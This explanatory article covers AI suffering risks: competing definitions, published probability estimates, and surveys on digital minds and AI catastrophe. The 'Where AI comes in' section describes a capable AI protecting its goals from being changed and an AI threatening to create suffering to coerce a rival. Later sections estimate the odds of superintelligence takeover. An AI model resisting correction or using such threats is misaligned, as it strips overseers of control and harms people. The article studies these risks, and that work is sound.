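# How likely are AI suffering risks, and can they be reduced? Probability estimates and objections

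## What is an AI suffering risk, and how is its priority judged?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which most writers on the subject take to mean far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. An AI suffering risk is one in which advanced artificial intelligence causes the suffering, gives people the power to cause it, or itself suffers. The last case requires digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds can exist.

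Most of the research comes from two small organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly the Foundational Research Institute) and the Center for Reducing Suffering. Both developed around effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where time and money do the most good. Many in that movement already worried about existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that this definition groups an empty universe with a universe full of misery, although by many people's values the misery is much worse. They also complained that people often use "existential risk" to mean only extinction, which leaves out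 how good or bad a surviving civilisation would be.

The practical dispute is whether preventing astronomical suffering deserves priority over, or alongside, preventing human extinction. People who disagree do not always mean the same thing by "s-risk".

### Three definitions

Max Daniel gave the most common definition of a suffering risk, or s-risk, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's conference talk *S-risks* (2017). On this definition, an s-risk threatens severe suffering across the cosmos, in an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel built the definition on two dimensions that Bostrom had used to sort risks. Scope is the number of individuals an outcome affects, and severity is how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Daniel compares s-risks to factory farming, which is roughly as severe but far smaller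 in scope.

Factory farming is not large enough to count as an s-risk, even though it may account for a large share of all the suffering in history. Farmers killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to Anthony DiGiovanni in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Tobias Baumann explains in *A typology of s-risks* (2018) that the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Baumann's baseline is current suffering and Daniel's is all suffering to date, but neither gives a figure for it. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Simon Knutsson (2025) notes that writers on s-risks generally include futures with many fortunate lives, so long as they also contain vast severe suffering.

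Althaus and Gloor instead define an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average amount of suffering across all possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. They count only suffering that present or future people, or their successors, might be able to influence. The published text of Daniel's talk also opens with this definition, before giving the historical one.

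An event could involve more suffering than all of Earth's history and still be small compared with the suffering already expected in the future. It would then meet Daniel's definition of an s-risk but not the one Althaus and Gloor propose. Because their definition depends partly on what someone expects of the future, two people could disagree about whether a scenario is an s-risk even if neither is mistaken about the scenario itself.

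The narrowest definition limits the term to futures so bad that it would have been better for humanity to die out. *'S-risks'*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that definitions vary, and its estimates of likelihood depend heavily on which one is used. The profile says the future will very likely hold at least some suffering and could hold far more than Earth has yet seen, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely.

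Althaus and Gloor offer an example that helps in keeping all this apart. Take a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and suppose some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber the people alive today by more than a quadrillion to one, so this is an s-risk. But there would also be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Intelligent life has survived and spread, and nearly everything anyone hoped for from it has come about, so there has been no existential catastrophe. (Althaus and Gloor grant one weak exception: the future would have been better still had those 10^25 beings been happy too.)

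Daniel imagines a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Whether it fulfils or destroys humanity's potential depends on whether the happiness outweighs the suffering, which is a question about values. Extinction without great suffering, for example from an asteroid, is an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. An AI killing everyone and then filling the galaxy with suffering digital minds would be both.

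### Where AI comes in

DiGiovanni gives three reasons for concentrating on AI. It could make large-scale space settlement possible, allowing populations far larger than one planet can hold. It could give enormous computing resources to agents willing to cause suffering. And it could produce lock-in, a state of affairs that is nearly impossible to change. The argument for lock-in is that an AI with its own goals evaluates every plan by its current goals. A plan that lets someone alter those goals will usually score badly, because a future version with different goals would no longer pursue the current ones. So a sufficiently capable system has a reason to protect its goals from change, and if it also wins out over its rivals, those goals may shape the very long run.

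Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of agents pursuing some other aim, who either do not care about the harm or will not make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. For instance, an advanced AI might run huge numbers of detailed simulations to predict how others will behave, and the simulated minds might suffer. In an agential s-risk, somebody intends harm, either out of sadism, hatred or vengefulness or as a tactic, as when one AI system in a conflict threatens to create suffering unless its rival gives way. Natural s-risks involve suffering that occurs without any powerful agent causing it, like the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth. AI would be involved in these mainly by failing to act, if an AI-run civilisation reached planets full of suffering animals and left them alone despite having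 the means to help. If it spread wildlife to new planets itself, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, since nobody has observed life elsewhere. The boundaries between categories are not entirely settled. 80,000 Hours, summarising the same scheme, classes some harm done out of indifference as agential, whereas Baumann treats indifference as a mark of incidental risks.

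### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The priority of s-risks depends on how bad they would be, how probable they are, whether anyone can prevent them, and how many people are already trying. S-risks are by definition the worst risks, those with the largest scope and the greatest severity. Daniel rejects the argument that this alone makes preventing them the best thing to do. If their probability were zero, or if nothing anyone did made a difference, there would be no point in working on them.

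Effective altruists usually handle these questions with three factors. Scale is how much is at stake. Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce the problem. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving first developed the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a product, which one can write like this:

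good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra person)

The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the units cancel to leave the quantity on the left. Some invented numbers show the last term at work. Suppose that doubling the effort on a problem would solve 1% of it. If 100 people work on it today, each newcomer solves about 0.01% of the problem. If 10,000 people do, each newcomer solves about 0.0001%. The reasoning behind this is that people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find less that is easy to do. (It works only if others have passed the problem over for bad reasons. Sometimes they have looked and found nothing useful to do.)

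Because the three factors multiply, a value near zero for any one of them greatly lowers the product. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which lies behind almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Few institutes work directly on its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve, and that counts heavily against working on it now. However, 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* says that an extremely large and neglected problem may be worth tackling even if it looks hard, since a high enough score on one factor can make up for a low score on another.

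Unlike ageing, which is already happening, an s-risk may never occur, so its scale has to include its probability. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the probability of a catastrophe halves, its scale in this sense also halves, other things equal.

80,000 Hours warns that assessing a problem's scale under one definition and its neglectedness under another will distort the result, and this kind of mistake is easy to make with s-risks. Someone could take a high probability from the broad definition (more suffering than Earth has seen, perhaps amid much more happiness) and multiply it by the badness of an outcome worse than extinction. The result would be enormous, but it wouldn't describe any actual risk.

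### Weighing suffering against happiness

Even with the facts settled, people would disagree about scale, because they disagree about how much suffering matters compared with happiness.

The medical ethics article *Does disease incite a stronger moral appeal than health?* describes the symmetric view as the position that the obligation to promote other people's wellbeing is as strong as the obligation to reduce their suffering. The best-known form of this view is classical utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Someone who holds the symmetric view has good reason to prevent suffering, but would also consider it a great loss if extinction prevented a very happy future.

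Suffering-focused views give foremost priority to reducing suffering. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, stress that this priority is a matter of degree and that the views come in many kinds. Strong versions hold that only suffering, or only bad things, count. Weaker versions give happiness some weight, but give suffering more. Some versions consider more than consequences, combining a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. Karl Popper, quoted in *Compassionate Principlism*, expressed the underlying idea that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway.

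DiGiovanni compares two people's views by asking whether each would accept an act that leads to one more experience of kidney stones and a thousand more experiences of falling in love. If only one of them accepts it, the other has the more suffering-focused ethics. The two differ in what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes, by a person's own values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering.

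If happy lives are as good as unhappy lives are bad, the earlier example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones is extremely good on a symmetric view. To judge it worse than extinction, a person would have to give each unhappy life more than ten billion times the weight of a happy one, or believe, as some people do, that no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering. So whether someone calls a future a "worse-than-extinction outcome" depends partly on their values, which is not true of Daniel's historical definition.

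Talk of "equal weight" and "more weight" also presupposes that happiness and suffering have sizes that can be measured on a single scale, independently of anyone's values. Knutsson (2016) doubts this. If judgments of size depend partly on values, two people may agree that equal amounts deserve equal weight and still disagree about whether a given instance of happiness is as large as a given instance of suffering. That disagreement is as real as one about weights, but harder to express as a number.

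Neither kind of view settles what to work on. A person with symmetric values might put s-risks first on finding them likely and easy to reduce, and a person with suffering-focused values might work on something else after concluding that nobody can affect them. (Gloor's terms "downside-focused" and "upside-focused" describe the priorities that value systems lead to in practice.)

### The objections

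Advocates of working on s-risks argue that these risks do well enough on all three factors, and critics doubt each one. One objection is that such outcomes are too improbable to matter. Nothing on this scale has ever happened, and, as DiGiovanni acknowledges, most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than more suffering. Another objection is that the scenarios are too speculative to support any probability, high or low. Baumann offers them only as informed guesses, and points out that scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb.

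Critics also say that s-risks are too hard to influence. The events may be far in the future, and the effects of anything done now may fade or even turn out harmful by then. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we can't tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Finally, the work may not be neglected. Few people focus mainly on s-risks, but Daniel conceded in 2017 that some ordinary research on AI safety and policy already reduces them, whether or not the researchers have suffering in mind.

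## What probabilities have individual researchers and organisations published?

Few people have published a probability for a future full of suffering. Michael Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, looked for predictions about futures in which civilisation survives but falls far short of its potential, and found only three sets, including an old one by Dickens. The other two were by Brian Tomasik, who has written at length about suffering in the far future, and Pablo Stafforini, then ranked 16th on the forecasting site Metaculus. All three had answered questions from a list Tomasik wrote. The most relevant question was about settling space.

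### Will settling space add to suffering?

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) gives a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it reduces. Tomasik began the essay in December 2011 and last revised it in July 2019, so the estimate may date from after 2011. It leaves out happiness and any bargain that people worried about suffering might strike with people who want to colonise space.

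Colonisation could create vastly more minds, but Tomasik's probability that it would increase suffering is not close to 100%, because the comparison is with what would happen otherwise, and aliens might colonise the same space. Tomasik illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose colonisation guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, and colonisation by a typical alien species would cause 1 unit. If aliens would otherwise take over the same region with probability P, staying at home leads to P units on average, so going causes less suffering when P is above 0.5. But human values might lose control of the process to a rogue AI or to evolutionary competition, in which case Tomasik again assumes 1 unit. If there is a 50% chance of that, going leads to (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 units on average, so P would have to be above 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident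 about alien colonists, but gives uncertainty over these inputs as a main reason for not being surer that colonisation would add to suffering.

In a list of beliefs on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik answers the same question with 72%. He warns that most numbers on the list are quick, intuitive guesses about rather vague propositions. The two-point difference is therefore not meaningful.

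An earlier version of the list used the looser wording "Human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens". Tomasik gave this 72%, Stafforini 1% and Dickens 40%, but much of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Tomasik meant that colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented, while Stafforini and Dickens took the sentence to mean that suffering would outweigh happiness. Their values may have influenced how they read it. Tomasik gives 90% of the weight among altruistic values to a form of negative utilitarianism, which judges acts by how far they reduce suffering. Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, has since given that view a credence of 1%.

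Stafforini did notice the ambiguity. In *My beliefs* (2015), he called it virtually certain, at 99%, that colonisation would leave more suffering than there was before. Tomasik's 72% was for a slightly different claim, that colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented. If human colonists caused more suffering than exists today but kept out aliens who would have caused even more, Stafforini's claim would be true and Tomasik's false. This difference helps to explain why Stafforini, who was much more optimistic than Tomasik, gave the higher probability.

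After Dickens published the three answers side by side, Tomasik acknowledged that the question was badly worded and answered the other version too. Tomasik put the chance of more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them, at slightly under 50%. Stafforini disowned both the 1% and the 99%, and advised putting very little weight on the whole 2015 list. The replacement, Stafforini's *My beliefs, updated*, gives 10%, with "highish" resilience. (Stafforini defines resilience as the likelihood that more thought would change the number. The high ratings sit mostly beside near-certainties, though, so they presumably mean that it *wouldn't*.)

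The updated list keeps the loose wording, but Stafforini says the comments from 2015 still largely hold, so the same reading probably applies. On that reading, the answers are 10% for Stafforini, 40% for Dickens and a little under 50% for Tomasik. The gap between Tomasik and Stafforini shrinks from 71 percentage points to less than 40, which is still large. Dickens's 40% may be out of date, because by 2020 Dickens no longer entirely agreed with the answers given in about 2017.

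Even with a probability near one half, Tomasik does not conclude that a classical utilitarian should be indifferent to colonisation, because a few unlikely but extremely good or extremely bad futures could dominate the expected value. He finds it plausible that the extremely good ones are likelier. In a separate forum discussion, one commenter expected the typical future not to be great, but gave less than a 10% chance that a year's research by the wisest people in effective altruism would find the future negative *in expectation* on roughly symmetric values. That estimate is about what researchers would conclude about the average over all futures, not about the chance that things actually go badly.

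All of the space estimates are also conditional on colonisation. Tomasik gives a 50% chance that intelligence from Earth will colonise the entire galaxy, Dickens gave 20%, and Stafforini's updated list has 15%. Multiplying these by each person's estimate of the chance that suffering outweighs happiness gives a little under 25% for Tomasik, 8% for Dickens and 1.5% for Stafforini. These products are rough because they assume that a bad result is as likely for a galaxy-wide civilisation as for a smaller one, and they leave out futures in which people settle only part of the galaxy.

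Dickens's newer estimates, from 2020, drop the condition about space. Dickens gave a 1 in 2 chance of a "fast" existential catastrophe, 1 in 3 of a long-lasting civilisation that is net negative or only weakly net positive, 1 in 6 of one that is fairly good but far from its best, and 1 in 50 of one that achieves its potential. (These add up to slightly more than 100%, which Dickens left alone to avoid suggesting too much precision.) If no fast catastrophe happens, these estimates imply a chance of nearly two thirds that the outcome is net negative or only weakly net positive.

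The 1 in 3 is less alarming than it may sound, because it includes "weakly net positive" civilisations, which might just be ones in which people live decently on Earth until the sun expands. It also includes futures that are worse than nothing, such as a galaxy in which human settlers have spread the misery of wild animals, and Dickens doesn't say how the probability divides between the two. The estimate is not specific to AI. Dickens offers it for transparency and does not expect to predict the long-run future reliably.

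### Would human control of AI mean less suffering?

One question on Tomasik's list bears directly on suffering from AI. Tomasik gives a 52% probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would lead to less suffering in expectation under human control than if nobody controlled it. Stafforini's updated list gives 5% to nearly the same proposition, "as judged by the beliefs I would hold" after ten more years of thinking about the problem.

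Stafforini wrote in 2015 that uncontrolled AGI would probably result in no suffering at all, and expected a future under human control to contain at least some suffering, though also much more happiness. The 5% therefore need not reflect pessimism about human control, since someone can expect humanity's future to be very good and still think that losing control of AI would mean less suffering.

Tomasik is less sure that uncontrolled AI would leave the universe free of pain. He argues that even a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to do science, might experiment on sentient creatures, and would need huge numbers of intelligent robots to run its factories. His estimate is close to 50% because some such systems might cause much more suffering than a humane AI and others less.

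In another forum discussion, one commenter gave a rare set of probabilities for what would happen if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) took over and had goals that people would not want. The commenter assigned 30% to a "weak dystopia", 60% to a future of little value with no conscious beings, and 10% to a similarly poor future with conscious beings. Before adjusting for other people's views, the commenter would have split the probability about evenly between the weak dystopia and the future without conscious beings. All these figures assume the takeover has happened, so the 30% is not the overall chance of an AI dystopia.

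### Comparisons with extinction

Researchers who work on s-risks have tended to compare them with extinction instead of giving a percentage. Daniel, using the historical definition, argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Daniel reasoned that s-risks require no technology that people worried about AI aren't already considering, so anyone who worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks bears the burden of proof. But two outcomes can depend on the same technology and still differ greatly in probability. An AI that feels nothing could kill everyone, while most of Daniel's examples also require machines that can suffer.

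Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor went slightly further in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), arguing that risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale are "of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". They compare these risks with extinction in general, whereas Daniel compares them with extinction from AI. All three were at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, so the two claims are closer to one organisation's view in 2017 than to independent findings.

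80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and gives this as part of its reason for concentrating on extinction. This guess is about outcomes worse than extinction, not s-risks in the broader sense, so it may not contradict the estimates above. 80,000 Hours also says it doesn't know how likely s-risks are, because there has been too little research.

Someone could consistently think that astronomical suffering is about as likely as extinction from AI, and that a future worse than extinction is much less likely than either. But Daniel's talk introduces s-risks as outcomes "even worse than extinction", and only a passage revised in 2019 discusses at any length a future in which happiness might outweigh the suffering. If most of the outcomes Daniel had in mind were worse than extinction, Daniel and 80,000 Hours still disagree about the odds.

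A forum writer who thinks s-risks deserve more work estimates that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as a multipolar takeoff, in which several competing AI systems become extremely powerful at about the same time. The writer calls this a wild guess and lets readers supply their own odds of a multipolar takeoff. A reader who thought one 50% likely would put the chance of an s-risk at 5%.

### The estimates side by side

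| Who | Date | Question | Answer | Subject | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | 2011, revised to 2019 | If humans or post-humans colonise space, will it cause more suffering than it reduces? | About 70% | Space | Counts suffering only |
| Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering | Undated | The same question, in slightly different words | 72% | Space | Mostly quick guesses, no precision implied |
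| Tomasik | After Dickens's 2020 essay | Would colonisation create more suffering than happiness, by a typical classical utilitarian's measure? | Slightly under 50% | Space | Expected value may be less evenly balanced |
| Stafforini | 2015 | Will colonisation "cause net suffering", read as more suffering than happiness? | 1% | Space | Later disowned |
| Stafforini | 2015 | Will there be more suffering than before colonisation? | 99% | Space | Later disowned |
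| Stafforini | Undated update | "Human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens" | 10% | Space | "Highish" resilience |
| Dickens | About 2017 | The same wording, read as more suffering than happiness | 40% | Space | No longer fully endorsed the old answers in 2020 |
| Dickens | 2020 | Will civilisation survive for a long time but turn out bad on balance, or only slightly good? | 1 in 3 | Any cause | Doesn't expect to predict reliably |
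| Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering | Undated | "Human-controlled AGI in expectation would result in less suffering than uncontrolled" | 52% | AI | Mostly quick guesses, no precision implied |
| Stafforini | Undated update | Nearly the same, as judged after ten more years of thought | 5% | AI | "Highish" resilience |
| Forum commenter | Undated | Weak dystopia, if a superintelligence has the wrong goals | 30% | AI | Rough; lowered in deference to others |
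| Daniel | 2017 | S-risks (historical definition) compared with AI-related extinction | Not much more unlikely | AI | Says s-risks may be unlikely |
| Sotala and Gloor | 2017 | Severe astronomical suffering compared with extinction | Comparable probability | Mainly AI | No percentage |
| 80,000 Hours | Undated | Outcomes worse than extinction compared with extinction | Much less likely | Any cause | A guess; too little research to know |
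| Forum writer | Undated | S-risk compared with a multipolar takeoff | One tenth | AI | A "wild guess" |

Apart from Tomasik repeating an answer, researchers come closest to answering the same question when they estimate the chance that suffering outweighs happiness in space, but only Tomasik specifies whose exchange rate between the two to use. Someone who thinks a minute of agony outweighs a year of contentment could agree with Stafforini about everything that will happen and still give a much higher number. The question about human control of AI also has two answers, with slightly different wording, but it asks which of two futures would contain less suffering, and both or neither could contain an astronomical amount.

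The space questions don't set a minimum amount of suffering either, so a colonised galaxy with barely more suffering than happiness would count as a yes, as would one with almost nothing but suffering. None of the percentages in the table is the overall probability of an AI s-risk under any definition in use.

### Wider collections and recent statements

In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) announced a collection meant to include every quantitative estimate of existential risk or similarly extreme outcomes. The May 2020 version has headings for total risk, AI, biological risks, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change, natural risks and miscellaneous risks, but none for suffering. Some entries must include futures full of suffering, without a separate probability for them. For example, Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned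 AI by 2120 covers any outcome that permanently destroys humanity's potential, whether or not anyone survives.

The database shows that comparisons with extinction do little to narrow the probability of s-risks. Its estimates of existential catastrophe from AI range from James Fodor's 0.05% over a hundred years to Buck Shlegeris's 50% with no stated time period. Fodor considered only one way in which AI might cause a catastrophe, and says that nobody should take the number very seriously. If s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than AI-related extinction, a reader who starts from Fodor's figure will put them at a few chances in ten thousand at most, while one who starts from Shlegeris's might say 20% or 30%.

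Aird lists several reasons to distrust these numbers. Many are quick guesses, it's often hard to tell what they are estimates of, and the people who make them tend to be unusually worried about the subject. Aird adds on the front sheet, last updated in May 2023, that the estimators had often seen one another's answers. This is also true of the suffering estimates, since Stafforini was responding to Tomasik's list and Dickens posted the 40% in the comments under Stafforini's. Still, Aird thinks such numbers are probably better for making decisions than words like "plausible", and possibly much better.

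More recent lists of AI predictions also give no probability for astronomical suffering. One is Jacy Anthis's *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021, last updated in March 2026), which is modelled partly on Tomasik's and Stafforini's lists. Anthis gives a 70% probability that AGI will not lead to the extinction of human society, and 67% that artificial consciousness will emerge as AI becomes more capable. Anthis has changed some predictions a good deal. Since early 2022, the date by which Anthis considers AGI as likely as not has moved from 2062 to 2032, but the public change log shows no revision to the extinction or consciousness figures.

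Anthis also gives a 75% probability that a single superintelligence will stay ahead long enough to become more powerful than any government. That leaves at most 25% for a multipolar takeoff, so s-risk would be no more than 2.5% under the forum writer's one-tenth rule. This figure combines the forum writer's wild guess with Anthis's tentative belief, and Anthis has not endorsed it.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs beyond human power to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, or about 24% overall. Any s-risk that leaves humanity alive would fall within that 24%, which also covers engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AIs whose goals are only partly wrong.

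That group includes an AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values. Alexander thinks things would probably go fine even after most successful coups, because a secure dictator in a world of plenty would have no reason for brutality except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. This is a reason to expect less deliberate cruelty, but it barely applies to incidental s-risks, which could arise under a ruler who is merely indifferent to animals or digital minds.

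## What do surveys of experts show?

No published survey appears to include expert estimates of how likely astronomical suffering is. Researchers have surveyed experts about the welfare of digital minds, but did not ask how bad things could get. They have also surveyed experts about catastrophes caused by AI, but did not separate suffering from extinction.

### Forecasts about digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, came closest. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. The survey covered only digital minds with roughly a typical human's welfare capacity or more. (Welfare capacity is how far something can be benefited or harmed.)

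The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create them. The median probability of this happening was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Estimates for 2040 differed by group, with a median of about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to support firm conclusions.

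Caviola and Saad then told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and asked how quickly the total welfare capacity of all digital minds would grow. The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, two years to match a million, five to match a billion and ten to match a trillion, which is more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. A few participants expected much slower growth, which raised the mean to 89 years for a billion humans and almost 500 for a trillion, excluding people who answered "never".

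In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) also arrived at large numbers, by modelling demand for such systems and the supply of computer chips. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The estimates include systems based on visible traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not the systems feel anything.

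If these forecasts are even roughly right, there could soon be enough digital minds for suffering on an enormous scale. But the forecasts are of welfare capacity, which is the same whether the minds are contented or miserable. It would also be a mistake to combine the growth estimates with the 73% probability that digital minds will ever exist, because growth might be much slower if the first one arrived in 2090. One participant pointed out that if someone makes one by 2040, they are presumably easy to make, and more would follow quickly.

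### Would digital minds be happy or unhappy?

Caviola and Saad also asked participants to rate the expected net welfare of all digital minds in existence ten years after the first, again assuming a machine-learning mind by 2040. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 52 who answered, 20% expected a negative balance. The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, so the group leaned slightly positive.

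The optimists argued that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happier ones might work or sell better, and that some could alter their own internal states to avoid suffering. The pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, and companies to optimise them for usefulness without considering how they feel. Some also worried that training itself could be painful.

The 20% is the share of respondents, about ten people, who expected a negative balance. It is not a one-in-five chance that digital minds will suffer on balance, since none of the 52 respondents gave a probability. Suppose every respondent saw a 30% chance of a terrible outcome and a 70% chance of a wonderful one. They might all choose 5 or 6, and no one would be counted as expecting a negative balance. Someone who expected millions of digital office assistants to be slightly bored, meanwhile, could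 choose 3 without expecting anything close to an s-risk. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that a positive balance is compatible with catastrophes for digital minds, just as human history could be good on balance despite its many catastrophes. They suggest that future surveys ask directly how likely such catastrophes are and how severe they would be.

The question also covers only the first decade, while many scenarios that worry s-risk researchers involve settling space and could take far longer. It leaves out animals, and the threshold for welfare capacity excludes simpler digital minds. Caviola and Saad mention two kinds that might exist in large numbers: "suffering sub-routines", which are parts of larger programs that might themselves be able to suffer, and AI workers designed to live only briefly. Respondents whose main fear is suffering in systems like these could not express it on the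 seven-point scale.

Caviola and Saad recruited participants partly through digital minds research groups and their own professional contacts, and they warn that their sample probably over-represents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. Most participants reported some connection to communities such as effective altruism, AI safety or the online forum LessWrong. Pablo Stafforini and Jacy Anthis, who have published their own probability estimates, both took part, so the survey is not entirely independent of those estimates.

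This kind of selection would tend to produce higher probabilities that digital minds will exist and earlier dates for their arrival. A broader survey by Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which Caviola and Saad cite, offers some reassurance on timing. In it, 582 AI researchers gave a median probability of 25% that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2034, and 70% by 2100. The definitions differ, but the numbers are close to those from the smaller group. There is no similar check for the net welfare estimates, and it isn't obvious in which direction selection would bias them. People might study digital minds because they expect them to be mistreated, or because they hope for a future full of happy ones.

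### What AI researchers mean by "extremely bad"

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The latest published results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from 2024. The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes it in detail. AI Impacts changes its questions very little between surveys, so problems with the 2023 wording probably affect the others too.

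Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 38% of respondents gave this option at least 10%. The median was 5% and the mean was 9%, down from a mean of 14% a year earlier.

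The option combines extinction with anything worse, so it covers both a painless end to humanity and centuries of torture under an AI-backed dictator. The 5% is also not an upper limit on the probability respondents would give to s-risks, because the question concerns the impact on *humanity*. Someone who expected people to flourish thanks to the labour of a trillion suffering digital minds could have put that future under "extremely good".

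Grace and colleagues also gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answers were 5% or 10%, similar to those for "extremely bad" outcomes. They take this as a hint that most of the outcomes people had in mind were extinction or disempowerment. That may be right, but subtracting one answer from the other does not give the probability of other extremely bad outcomes. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean for the most general of the three questions was 16.2%. That is higher than the 9% for all extremely bad outcomes, so the remainder would be negative. Permanent disempowerment could also involve terrible suffering, if whoever held power was cruel.

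In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace lists this ambiguity among the most serious limitations. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for a fairly small part of the probability.

In 2023, respondents also rated how much concern 11 possible AI problems deserve over the next thirty years. Of those respondents, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Such a regime might cause an s-risk, but the answers don't show whether respondents were concerned because they thought a problem was likely or because they thought it would be disastrous. None of the 11 problems was about suffering in animals or AI systems.

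AI Impacts used much better sampling than the survey of digital minds experts. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk in the invitation, and 15% responded. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole group. These results are therefore better evidence of what a profession thinks, but the question is less relevant to AI suffering.

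### Tournaments and newer surveys

Forecasting tournaments could help because they recruit people with a record of accurate prediction and often have them discuss their reasons. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. This question avoids the ambiguity about extinction because it excludes every future in which people survive and suffer.

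More recent surveys have mostly kept the combined categories. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes like human extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. It is unclear how much weight those answers deserve, and they don't separate out suffering either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, which people could hold for many reasons besides suffering.

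The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much results can depend on who is surveyed. Before the event, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the AI researchers' mean. Small changes to the wording and AI progress since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but people who attend a talk on existential risk are also more likely to be worried about it.

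Dickens's 2020 essay also includes a poll, but its average isn't useful because only 12 people responded and their answers varied widely. The essay's main subject is also different, because Dickens's definition of a disappointing future excludes dystopias, including some of the worst s-risks.

### A better survey question

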